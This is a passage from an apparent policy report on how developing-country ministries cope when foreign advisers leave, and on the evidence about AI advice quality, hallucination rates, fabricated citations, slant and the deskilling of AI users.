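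The government expanded schooling, sent citizens to universities abroad and moved them into posts as they qualified. Britain supported the budget at first. Diamond mining began in the early 1970s, and the revenue helped pay for education, public services and the new officials' salaries. Because the expatriates left gradually, their successors could often work alongside them before taking over.

Keeping expatriates for so long delayed promotion for ambitious citizens. A foreign official also has an obvious interest in deciding that no local candidate is ready yet. The policy depended on political leaders who would neither rush the handover to citizens nor let it stall.

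This account follows the familiar outline of the history and does not come from an evaluation like SIGAR's. Botswana's ministries also never faced a sudden departure of advisers, so we can't tell how they would have coped with one. Botswana built its civil service during one of the world's longest periods of rapid economic growth, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the staffing policy and how much from diamonds. The two were probably connected, since officials who could negotiate well with mining companies would have brought in more of the money that paid to train their successors.

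### Rwanda

Long before Rwanda signed an agreement with Anthropic in 2026, it took firm control of its human advisers. Under its Strategic Capacity Building Initiative, the government chose a few priorities, placed advisers inside the agencies responsible and coordinated support from several donors. The Center for Global Development calls this a strong model for technical assistance. It notes that Rwanda now has the highest World Bank score for the quality of public administration and, after adjusting for income, the best result in the world on the Blavatnik Index of Public Administration.

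Those scores cover the whole administration, so they can't show what the advisers contributed. Mozambique also did well on an assessment of its public finances even though its practice lagged behind its laws. Rwanda's leaders might have improved the civil service without the initiative, and the Center for Global Development itself warns that not every country has such focused leadership.

Even a determined government could direct only part of the help it received. *Unfinished Agenda or Overtaken by Events?* (Keijzer, 2013) compares how Mozambique, Nepal, Rwanda and Vietnam managed outside support for building capacity. Rwanda had the strongest central control, but all four found donors' practices hard to manage. Aid paid for 60 percent of Rwanda's health budget, with impressive results, but donors concentrated too much on some diseases, and much of the technical help bypassed government systems.

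The Center for Global Development does not describe how the initiative's advisers left or what their counterparts did on their own afterward. The Rwandan case therefore helps show how a government can choose and direct outside experts, but it is weak evidence about what happens after they leave. A ministry's high score while advisers are still there would not establish whether it depends on them.

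### Planned and abrupt exits

| | Papua New Guinea | Afghanistan | Botswana | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the outsiders? | Both governments, for the seconded Australians | Mostly donors | The government | The government set priorities, with donor support |
| Did the state fund local posts? | Partly, with 20–40% vacant | Yes, but at pay far below donors' | Yes, increasingly from diamond revenue | Unclear, and donors funded much of the health budget |
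| Was the exit planned? | Announced five months ahead, without regard to readiness | No | Yes, post by post | Unclear |
| What happened to the work? | No recorded failure, but little measurement | Basic functions continued, while much senior expertise was lost | Citizens gradually took over | Administration scores well, but no clear record of work after advisers left |
| What else could explain it? | Falling commodity prices and budget cuts | War, a change of regime and the loss of aid | Diamonds and stable leadership | Strong political leadership |

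Choosing the advisers jointly did not protect Papua New Guinea from losing them suddenly. Callan and Saneto found that joint selection worked reasonably well within each agency, but the two governments' steering committee seldom met and gave little strategic direction. The reviewers recommended agreeing on what standard each agency should reach, and by when, before starting another phase. Without such a target, a prime minister who wants advisers to leave and an agency that wants to keep them can both claim to be right.

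Money for local posts seems to matter more. Botswana could promote a trained citizen because it had a salary to offer. Afghanistan had trained people in the right offices, but the government could not match their pay. Training can also fail to increase the number of skilled staff. DFAT cites a review that found Australia had supported the training of 400 midwives in Papua New Guinea since 2011, but almost as many others had retired, died, lost their jobs or moved to other work.

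An exit plan is not enough either. Grevstad and Hauglin judged the postwar practice of pairing experts with local counterparts a failure, even though it included one. Under Botswana's plan, by contrast, an expatriate's departure depended on having a qualified successor rather than on the end of a project. A fixed date has the advantage of forcing people to prepare, but only if they believe it will be kept, as the Afghan government's failure to prepare suggests.

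How much help is lost at once also matters. When the 15 advisers in Papua New Guinea left, more than 100 others remained, and some of them could presumably answer questions from officials who had worked with those who left. Afghan ministries lost money, leaders and foreign contacts within weeks. If a company cut off a hosted AI model that many ministries used, the loss would be closer to the Afghan case in one respect, because every office would lose the same help on the same day.

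In other respects, losing an AI model should be easier. It wouldn't cause ministry staff to flee or leave for better-paid jobs, and a rival model might be available within hours. The Afghan finance systems suggest that a tool can outlast its foreign sponsors if local staff know how to run it and keep control of it.

### How far four cases can go

These four countries are well known partly because of how their stories ended, which makes it easy to find a pattern that means little. Suppose a researcher counts Botswana and Rwanda as successes and the other two as failures, and looks for a feature that both successes had and both failures lacked. A feature assigned to each country by coin toss would fit one time in 16. The chance that at least one such feature would fit is about 18 percent if the researcher tried three, and about 48 percent if the researcher tried ten.

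The cases also leave out countries that would test the pattern, such as one that planned a careful handover and still failed, or one that expelled its advisers and did better. The direction of causation is uncertain too. A government that can choose its own experts, pay their successors and keep to a timetable already has considerable state capacity, so a planned exit may be partly a result of competence.

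Comparisons within a country avoid some of these problems. Six people left Afghanistan's anti-corruption office soon after a funding announcement, before the state collapsed. Their departures are stronger evidence than the collapse itself that the way donors paid staff left the government vulnerable. However, six people in one office is a small sample, and some may have had other reasons to leave.

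Papua New Guinea offered a larger opportunity for study because some agencies lost their Australian advisers in December 2015 while others kept theirs, under the same government and during the same budget crisis. Researchers could have compared how quickly each group completed its usual work before and after that date, and had independent experts grade a sample of the work. The government chose which posts to end, so the comparison would have been less reliable than a randomised trial, but researchers would have learned more about dependence from it than from the argument over whether officials were lazy.

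## Can a thinly staffed ministry tell good AI advice from bad?

A small ministry can catch an invented reference or a wrong sum if somebody takes the time to check. It will have much more trouble spotting advice that is sensible in general but wrong for its own mine, law or budget. The closest experiment was with small businesses in Kenya, where an AI adviser hurt the weaker firms and may have helped the stronger ones, so any conclusion about officials is an inference.

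### More to gain and more to lose

A ministry that knows less can learn more from good advice but is less able to spot bad advice. Suppose an AI system makes 20 suggestions for raising mining revenue. Sixteen are good and would bring in $1 million each, and four are bad. A well-staffed ministry has already thought of ten of the good ones and recognises all four bad ones, so it gains $6 million from the six good ones that are new to it. A thinly staffed ministry has thought of none and follows all 20, so it gains $16 million minus any losses from the four bad ones.

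If each bad suggestion costs $2 million, the thinly staffed ministry gains $16 million − $8 million = $8 million, more than the well-staffed one. If each costs $5 million, it loses $4 million, but catching one of the four would turn that loss into a gain of $1 million. With a better model that made only two bad suggestions among the 20, the ministry would gain $8 million even if each cost $5 million. A thinly staffed ministry can therefore follow AI advice fairly freely where mistakes are easy to undo, as with the layout of a budget report, but advice on a 25-year mining contract needs much more checking.

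Even accurate advice can lead to a worse decision if people stop looking for other information. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a medical example. A treatment greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps low-risk ones and harms a third group. An AI system tells the doctor, always correctly, whether the patient is severely ill. When the answer is no, the doctor skips a further test that could have identified the patients whom the treatment harms. The value of the doctor's decisions falls by about 17.6 percent, although in this example the savings on tests outweigh the loss. Similarly, an official who learns from AI that a mining company's construction costs are normal might not check the price at which it sells its ore.

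### The Kenyan trial

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 Kenyan business owners recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The median owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly chose which owners got free, unlimited use of an AI business adviser through WhatsApp. The adviser ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

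The researchers had adapted the adviser to Kenya. When owners asked about raising money, for example, it would suggest family, friends or a *chama*, an informal savings group, instead of venture capital. It gave three to five suggestions in reply to each question, and owners could type a number to learn more about one. The comparison group got business training guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers then surveyed both groups about revenue and profit four times over about two months.

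On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses that started below the median did nearly 10 percent worse because of it, while those above the median may have done over 15 percent better. The loss is better established than the gain. In the trial's appendix, Otis and colleagues correct for having tested several effects, and only the loss still meets the usual 5 percent standard.

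The stronger and weaker performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Owners received nearly two dozen suggestions on average. The weaker performers were especially likely to choose generic ones, such as cutting prices and advertising more. The stronger performers found changes that suited their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

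Generic advice, such as to cut prices, can lose a business money. A shopkeeper who buys a drink for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes 20 shillings. A 10 percent price cut halves that profit, so the shopkeeper must sell twice as many drinks to earn the same amount. The cut might suit a shop with high margins and many price-conscious customers, but somebody has to know whether the shop fits that description.

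Poor judgement may be only part of the explanation. The researchers sorted owners by revenue and profit, so the weaker group may also have had less cash to survive a failed experiment. The analysis of which advice owners chose was exploratory, and the owners reported their own results.

Owners who had been using ChatGPT at least once a week did not benefit detectably more or less than the others. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access", and that there is some evidence human coaches can help make up for a lack of it. This suggests that a ministry whose staff have taken a course on using chatbots would still need somebody who understands mining tax.

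### Would officials do any better?

GPT-4 is now several generations old. A current model would probably give fewer bad suggestions, and might prompt the shopkeeper for profit margins before recommending a price cut. But its information about the shop would still come only from the user, and an official seeking advice about a mine may leave out important facts without realizing they matter.

Colleagues, lawyers and ministers may review an official's proposal before anyone acts on it, a protection that most of the Kenyan owners lacked. But officials usually learn of mistakes much later than a shopkeeper, who can see takings fall within weeks of a price cut.

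Newer trials should show whether the Kenyan result holds with other tools. Cirera (2026) plans a final survey in 2027 for *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* describes a trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, is helping to test a voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania. Like the Kenyan trial, these all study businesses, so a trial with officials would still be worth running. Researchers could give finance ministry staff AI advice on old tax cases, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how many errors they catch.

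### How often do leading models guess?

A language model "hallucinates" when it presents something false as fact. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with hard factual questions on subjects that include law, business and health. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the correct answer, so a rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of its answers are wrong.

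The rates differ widely among the best models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

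Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the score with the hallucination rate gives a rough idea of what an official would get from 100 hard questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

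*Calculated from rounded scores, so rows may not add up to 100.*

Opus gets the most questions right, but about one in five of its full answers is wrong, compared with about one in 13 for Carbon. An expert who can spot the errors might prefer Opus for its seven extra correct answers. A ministry that can't spot them should probably prefer Carbon or Argon, because an official who gets "I don't know" at least knows to look elsewhere.

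Models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, it found that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. All three models in the table now give far more correct answers than wrong ones, even though the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. The test measures recall, so an official who uploads the tax code and asks about a particular clause should get fewer errors.

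Developers' own figures can differ widely from those of outside evaluators. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, then changed it to 2 percent later that day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that its figures would be its best estimate of performance. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 50 percent. The 2 percent and 50 percent figures could both be correct. If a model knew the answers to 96 percent of a set of easier questions and guessed wrongly on half of the rest, it would be wrong on 2 percent of all the questions but 50 percent of those it couldn't answer. But a procurement officer who compared one company's 2 percent with another's 50 percent could easily choose the wrong model.

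### Local law, budgets and languages

A model's overall error rate is a poor guide to how it handles Malawi's mining law. Models learn from text, and far more has been written about American tax than about Malawian tax. Some of a poor country's regulations may be available only in print. Where a law has changed, the training text may include more discussion of the old version than of the new one. The model may also fill a gap with a neighbouring country's rule. These are reasons to expect more errors on such questions, but they do not show how many more.

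Language is a related problem. In 2024 tests, language models scored much lower in African languages than in English, though newer models have probably narrowed the gap. The gap matters less for a finance ministry that works in English or French than for a health service that answers villagers' questions.

A ministry can test a model itself with few resources. Staff could write 50 questions to which they already know the answers, such as current royalty rates and last year's spending on roads, and count how many the model gets right, gets wrong or doesn't answer. If it got five wrong, the best estimate of its error rate would be 10 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent. A test of this size could rule out a very bad model but would not show which of two good ones is better. Staff also can't test the model on subjects that nobody in the ministry understands,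 where a test would be most useful.

### Invented references in official papers

Well-staffed governments have missed errors too. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report, for which it had paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000, on how the government enforces the conditions attached to welfare payments. According to Newsday (2025), the report contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that did not exist, apparently because of AI. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund and issued a corrected version. It also apologized in writing to the head of the department (Deloitte, 2025).

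Someone outside the department, the Sydney University health and welfare law researcher Chris Rudge, noticed the errors and alerted the media. Emails released by the department, DEWR, include a journalist's enquiry that passed on an academic's concerns, including some about references to works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Somebody who knows a small field well can quickly tell that a colleague never wrote a particular book. Experts at a country's universities can therefore protect a ministry that doesn't employ them, but a poor country may have no specialist in the subject.

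The South African government's draft AI policy had the same problem. The cabinet approved the draft in two meetings in March and April 2026, and the government published it on April 10 for two months of public comment, according to the African News Agency (2026). After journalists questioned the references, the communications ministry investigated and confirmed that some were fictitious. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10 percent of the academic references were fictitious.

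The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on April 26. According to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), he considered AI-generated citations the most plausible explanation and promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality control. Fasken (2026), another law firm, expected the country's approach to AI to stay much the same, because the draft followed a 2024 framework that remained in place. The direct effects were mainly delay and embarrassment.

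Officials could easily have caught the invented references. If one reference in ten is false, checking five at random gives a 41 percent chance of finding at least one. Checking 20 raises the chance to 88 percent, and one person could do it in an afternoon. Invented references are among the easiest AI errors to find because a source either exists or doesn't. A wrong assumption about how mining companies respond to taxes can't be found this way. These two cases came to light in countries with active journalists and universities, so the number of known cases elsewhere is a poor guide to how often such errors occur.

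### Slant is a different problem from error

Advice can be accurate and still favour one side. A model asked about a mining company's tax holiday might list five true arguments for attracting investors and two for protecting revenue. An official who checked each statement would find no errors, so they would have to notice which arguments were missing to detect the bias.

Governments influence how some AI models answer. China's rules for public AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models have refused some questions about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen protests, or answered with the government's position. A finance ministry should test whether a Chinese model also avoids questions about, say, the terms of Chinese loans. When researchers gave American models political questionnaires in 2023 and 2024, the answers were mostly left of centre, though they often changed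 with the wording of the question. In 2025 an American executive order told federal agencies to buy only models that met its standard of ideological neutrality, so companies that sell to them now have to consider the US government's view of neutrality.

Slanted AI advice can do harm without changing anyone's opinion, because officials copy text. If a model drafts a clause that favours investors and a busy official pastes it into a bill, the clause can become law.

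Asking an American and a Chinese model the same question is an easy way to find some kinds of slant. It works best on subjects where the two countries' interests differ, such as foreign loans, and less well where both models were trained on the same economics textbooks.

### One model, many ministries

Suppose ten finance ministries each ask for advice on the same kind of tax clause, and any adviser has a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong. With ten independent advisers, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one ministry gets bad advice, but practically no chance that all ten do. If all ten use one model, and any mistake it makes is repeated for every ministry, there is a 5 percent chance that all ten get bad advice and a 95 percent chance that none does. The expected number of ministries getting bad advice is 0.5 either way, but with a shared model the errors happen together.

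When several ministries get the same bad advice from one model, the errors are harder to notice. A finance ministry often checks its terms against its neighbours', and ten identical clauses look like good regional practice. A mining company could also ask the model the same question before negotiations and learn roughly what advice the ministries were likely to get.

Some advice fails only when many governments follow it. A country that offers a tax holiday may attract a mine that would otherwise have gone to its neighbour. If every country in the region follows a model's advice to offer one, they may all lose revenue without changing where the mines are built.

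Officials word their questions differently and upload different documents, so one model won't give identical advice to everyone. The Kenyan owners got similar suggestions and still made different choices. When somebody finds an error in a shared model, the developer can also correct it for every ministry at once, whereas if ten human advisers were making the same error, nine might never hear about it.

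### Human advisers and second opinions

Human advisers also make mistakes and have agendas, as officials in Mozambique and Cambodia found, and nobody publishes error rates for consultants. It is fair to compare AI with the adviser a ministry could actually get, who may be mediocre, slow or absent. On many routine questions, a current AI model is probably more accurate than that adviser.

A consultant is easier to hold responsible for bad advice than a chatbot provider. Australia got a partial refund, an apology and a corrected report from its consultant. An official who relies on an ordinary chatbot account is unlikely to get any of these, since the standard terms usually disclaim responsibility for accuracy.

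It is well worth using a second model to check the first model's sums, references and comparisons between a draft and the existing law. Suppose the first model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. If the second model catches 80 percent of those errors, only two remain. But if six of the 10 errors come from an outdated law that both models learned, the second model misses those six and catches only about three of the other four, leaving seven.

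The second model may also flag some correct answers as wrong. If it did this for one in ten, officials would have about 12 disputes to settle, nine of them false alarms. A tax expert could settle them in a morning, but a ministry without one might follow whichever model gave the more convincing explanation, without knowing whether it was right. Officials could ask for evidence they can check, such as the text of the current law, but some disputes will depend on judgement.

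The models also need to be different enough that they don't all miss the same things. For example, the three that rate documents for the OECD's toolkit all come from OpenAI and may have this problem. Adding more models can't supply a fact that none of them has, such as what the mining company really paid for its trucks. To find that out, the ministry has to get the invoices and send somebody to the mine.

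## Do people who work with AI gain or lose skill?

People who work with AI can gain or lose skill. In experiments that tested people without their AI, students and programmers who had let it do the work knew less than those who had never had it, but customer-support agents seemed to keep some of what it had taught them. Two studies of doctors had conflicting results. The effect probably depends on whether people use AI to understand a task or to avoid doing it. None of these people worked in a ministry, so applying the results to officials is an inference.

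### Doing better with AI is not the same as learning

Most trials of AI at work measure what people can do while they have it. In late 2024, for example, the British government gave Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That estimate doesn't show whether, if they lost Copilot, they would write better or worse memos than they did before they had it.

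AI can affect strong and weak staff differently even while they are using it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. With an AI assistant, the lowest-rated staff got better ratings from customers, while the highest-rated staff got worse ones and their customers were more likely to come back with the same problem. The experiment did not measure how well either group could work afterward without the assistant.

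*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites two studies of how using AI for office work affects skill. Wu and colleagues found that AI helped people write better emails, Facebook posts and performance reviews, but the improvement disappeared when they did later tasks alone. Wiles and colleagues found much the same when consultants without technical training used AI for data science, and compared the AI to an exoskeleton. These tasks resemble a good deal of a ministry's daily work. Neither study shows that people lost skills they had before using AI.

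### Students and programmers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI tutors on mathematics students in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at one large school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, another used a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints but not the answer, and a third practised without AI. All three groups then took a test without AI.

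KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that the students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on the test. These are relative differences, so if the students without AI had averaged 60 points, the chatbot users would have averaged about 50. The students with the tutoring version solved 127 percent more practice problems correctly but did about as well on the test as those without AI, so a teacher who saw only the practice results would have judged both versions very successful.

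The hints largely prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their own learning. Positive user experiences, such as those Anthropic reported for the Chidi tutor, are therefore weak evidence that anyone has learned more.

The experiment covered only one school and a small part of the mathematics course. Teenagers may also be more inclined to skip the work than officials who will have to defend their answers in parliament.

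Shen and Tamkin studied adults learning something new for a job. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a set of tools for making a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and a random half could ask an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Both groups then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

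The programmers who used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who did not, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time.

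Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they worked. When the averages for these categories are combined, the 12 people who relied on AI to write or repair the code scored about 33 percent. The 12 who asked for explanations or worked out the concepts scored about 69 percent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. Four people who just pasted in the AI's code took 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent. Two others had the AI write the code but then asked questions about it, and they took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. The four who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest score, at 24 percent.

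These groups give a rough idea of the teaching rate in the earlier skill equation. Compared with people who practised without AI, the heavy users learned only about a quarter as much and the others slightly more, assuming that someone who had never seen Trio would score 20 percent on the quiz. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so requiring everyone to ask for explanations might not raise their scores to 69 percent.

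The other main weaknesses are the small sample and the short timescale. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had learned in about half an hour, not what they remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged shortcuts, though officials often work under the same instruction. Both researchers did the study at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain an unfavourable result.

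An early trial run also showed how hard it is to keep people from using AI. About 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did in a second run that included an explicit warning. A ministry that tells trainees to write their first drafts without AI should expect some of them to ignore the instruction.

AI helped students learn in Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* reports a randomised trial by World Bank researchers in Edo State. First-year students at public senior secondary schools studied English after school for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. On a pen-and-paper test afterward, they scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students outside the programme, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile.

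The overall gain of 0.31 standard deviations gets more attention, but that test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which a programme built around a chatbot would naturally improve. The World Bank's *People-centered AI in education* equates this gain with 1.5 to 2 years of typical schooling, partly because students there normally learn little in a year. Teachers also guided the sessions, and the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of six weeks of additional teaching.

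AI-written explanations alone can also teach people. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who saw ChatGPT's worked solutions to mathematics problems improved by 17 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for those who got no help. The group that got help saw each solution step by step, whereas a student using an ordinary chatbot can just copy the final answer.

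### Doctors looking for polyps

Experienced professionals, unlike students, risk losing a skill they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Image-recognition AI, which is not a language model, can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of patients examined without AI in the three months after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted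 for patients' age and sex.

Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, which is less than before they ever used it. Something may therefore have lowered detection both with and without the AI, apart from any tendency to rely on it and pay less attention when it was off. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have had less time for each patient, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the extra patients could have affected the result.

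A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate after using AI was no better or worse than before. The rate for the six experienced doctors barely changed, from 28.3 percent before AI to 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards.

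The finding of no significant change doesn't rule out a real change, particularly for the beginners. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The adjusted results are consistent with a true rate without AI between about 27 and 39 percent, compared with 31.9 percent at the start. The beginners also gained about two years of experience during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The evidence is better for the experienced doctors, where the margin of error narrowly excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland.

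The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may fade once they stop using AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this is not just a dispute between two separate teams.

If that is right, something similar might happen in a ministry. An experienced tax official who has grown used to AI checking the sums could be careless for the first few weeks without it and then recover, but an official who never learned to do the sums would have no earlier skill to regain.

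### Customer-support agents during outages

The best evidence that people can keep what AI teaches them comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by text for a large software company. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour with the assistant, and new agents gained the most. After two months with AI, new agents did as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it.

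The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, which showed how agents coped without it. Their chats during outages were about 15 to 25 percent shorter than before they had AI. Agents who lost the assistant after one month were not much faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were. This improvement appeared only in agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start.

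Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that agents learned by trying the AI's suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. Before AI, they had only brief weekly coaching, in which managers often told them to speed up without explaining how, so the AI could fairly easily improve on their training.

But the outage results are imprecise. When the assistant was working, chats were only 10 to 15 percent shorter than before, and it would be odd if losing it made people faster still. Outages were rare and may have coincided with easier questions. The outage data also cover only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. Finally, an outage of a few hours tests what people know that day, which is very different from testing how they would manage without the system for a year.

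### Kenyan clinicians who needed fewer warnings

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system that checked clinicians' work at Penda Health, whose Nairobi clinics mostly serve people on low and middle incomes. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the system with 49 who did not, across 39,849 visits in early 2025. Most of the clinicians had three years of academic training and a one-year internship, less than a doctor has.

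The system, which ran on GPT-4o, checked the clinician's notes at several points in a visit, such as after the patient's history and after the diagnosis. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell offered optional advice. For a serious problem, a red warning interrupted the clinician with a reason and a suggested action. The clinician always made the final decision. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI.

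Some evidence also suggests that the clinicians learned. The AI ran for the comparison group too, but its warnings were hidden from those clinicians, so the researchers could compare how many warnings each group triggered. In the group with AI, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red warning fell from 45 percent to 35 percent over about eleven weeks, while in the comparison group it stayed between 45 and 50 percent. The first check looks at what clinicians have written before the AI comments on it, so those with AI seem to have been making fewer serious mistakes on their own.

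The clinicians knew that the AI would read their notes, so this does not test how they would perform without it. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, also triggered a red warning, so some clinicians may have learned mainly to complete the record, which is useful but not the same as diagnosing better. Patients in both groups reported similar recoveries.

Penda's managers also deserve some of the credit. In the first month, clinicians with AI left almost as many serious, or "red", warnings unresolved as the comparison group. Penda then sent colleagues to coach them and showed each one how they ranked against their peers. Among clinicians with AI, the share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20 percent, while it stayed at about 40 percent in the comparison group. The study can't show how much clinicians learned from the AI and how much from the coaches. OpenAI, whose model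 Penda used, paid for the research and helped analyse it.

Penda could run a proper withdrawal test with little extra work because its tool already has a silent mode. It could hide the warnings from some experienced users for a month and see whether their first drafts got worse. To protect patients, it could keep showing warnings about the most dangerous errors.

### What separates learning from deskilling?

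The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but it helps to compare them on what people did before they got the AI's answer and how they found out about their mistakes.

| Group | What the AI gave | Who tried first? | How did people notice mistakes? | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish students, ordinary chatbot | Answers on request | Often the chatbot | Mostly in the test | Worse than students who never had AI |
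| Turkish students, tutoring version | Hints | The student | During practice | Same as students who never had AI |
| Programmers who pasted in AI code | Finished code | The AI | Rarely, since the code worked | 39% on the quiz |
| Programmers who asked only about concepts | Explanations | The programmer | Error messages | 65% on the quiz |
| Customer-support agents | Suggested replies | Usually the AI | The customer's reaction | Faster than before AI |
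| Kenyan clinicians | Warnings with reasons | The clinician | Warnings and coaching | Not tested |
| Polish doctors | Marks on the screen | Both at once | Seldom | Found fewer adenomas |

Trying a task before getting help lets people discover what they don't know. The programmers without AI ran into more errors than the others and had to fix them alone, which probably explains why they scored higher on questions about finding errors. The Kenyan clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before the AI could object to it.

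But the support agents learned even though the AI usually suggested a reply before they had thought of one. They saw within about a minute how the customer reacted, and they would soon meet a similar question. Fast and frequent feedback may make up for not having tried first. The two programmers who had AI write the code and then questioned it also did very well, but two people are far too few to base a training course on.

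Whether AI gives reasons for its answers also seems to affect how much people learn. A worked solution or a hint gives people something they can reuse on the next problem, while a finished answer usually applies only to the current one. For example, a mark on a doctor's screen shows where a growth is, but not how the doctor could have spotted it alone.

What people would have done without AI matters just as much. The Turkish students could practise on their own, and the programmers had instructions and examples, so both groups already had a fairly good way to learn. AI did badly by comparison unless they used it with care. The Nigerian students would have had no extra lessons and the support agents only brief coaching, so AI could more easily improve on the alternative. A ministry where a skilled economist trains new staff therefore has more to lose from a chatbot that gives answers than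 a ministry where nobody knows how to value a mine.

### Would newer models change the results?

The language models in these experiments are all old. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and even GPT-4o is far behind current models. This may matter less for education than it seems. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* combined results from many studies and found no significant difference in learning between people who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used the more capable ChatGPT-4. This may be because the tasks rarely needed the better model's abilities.

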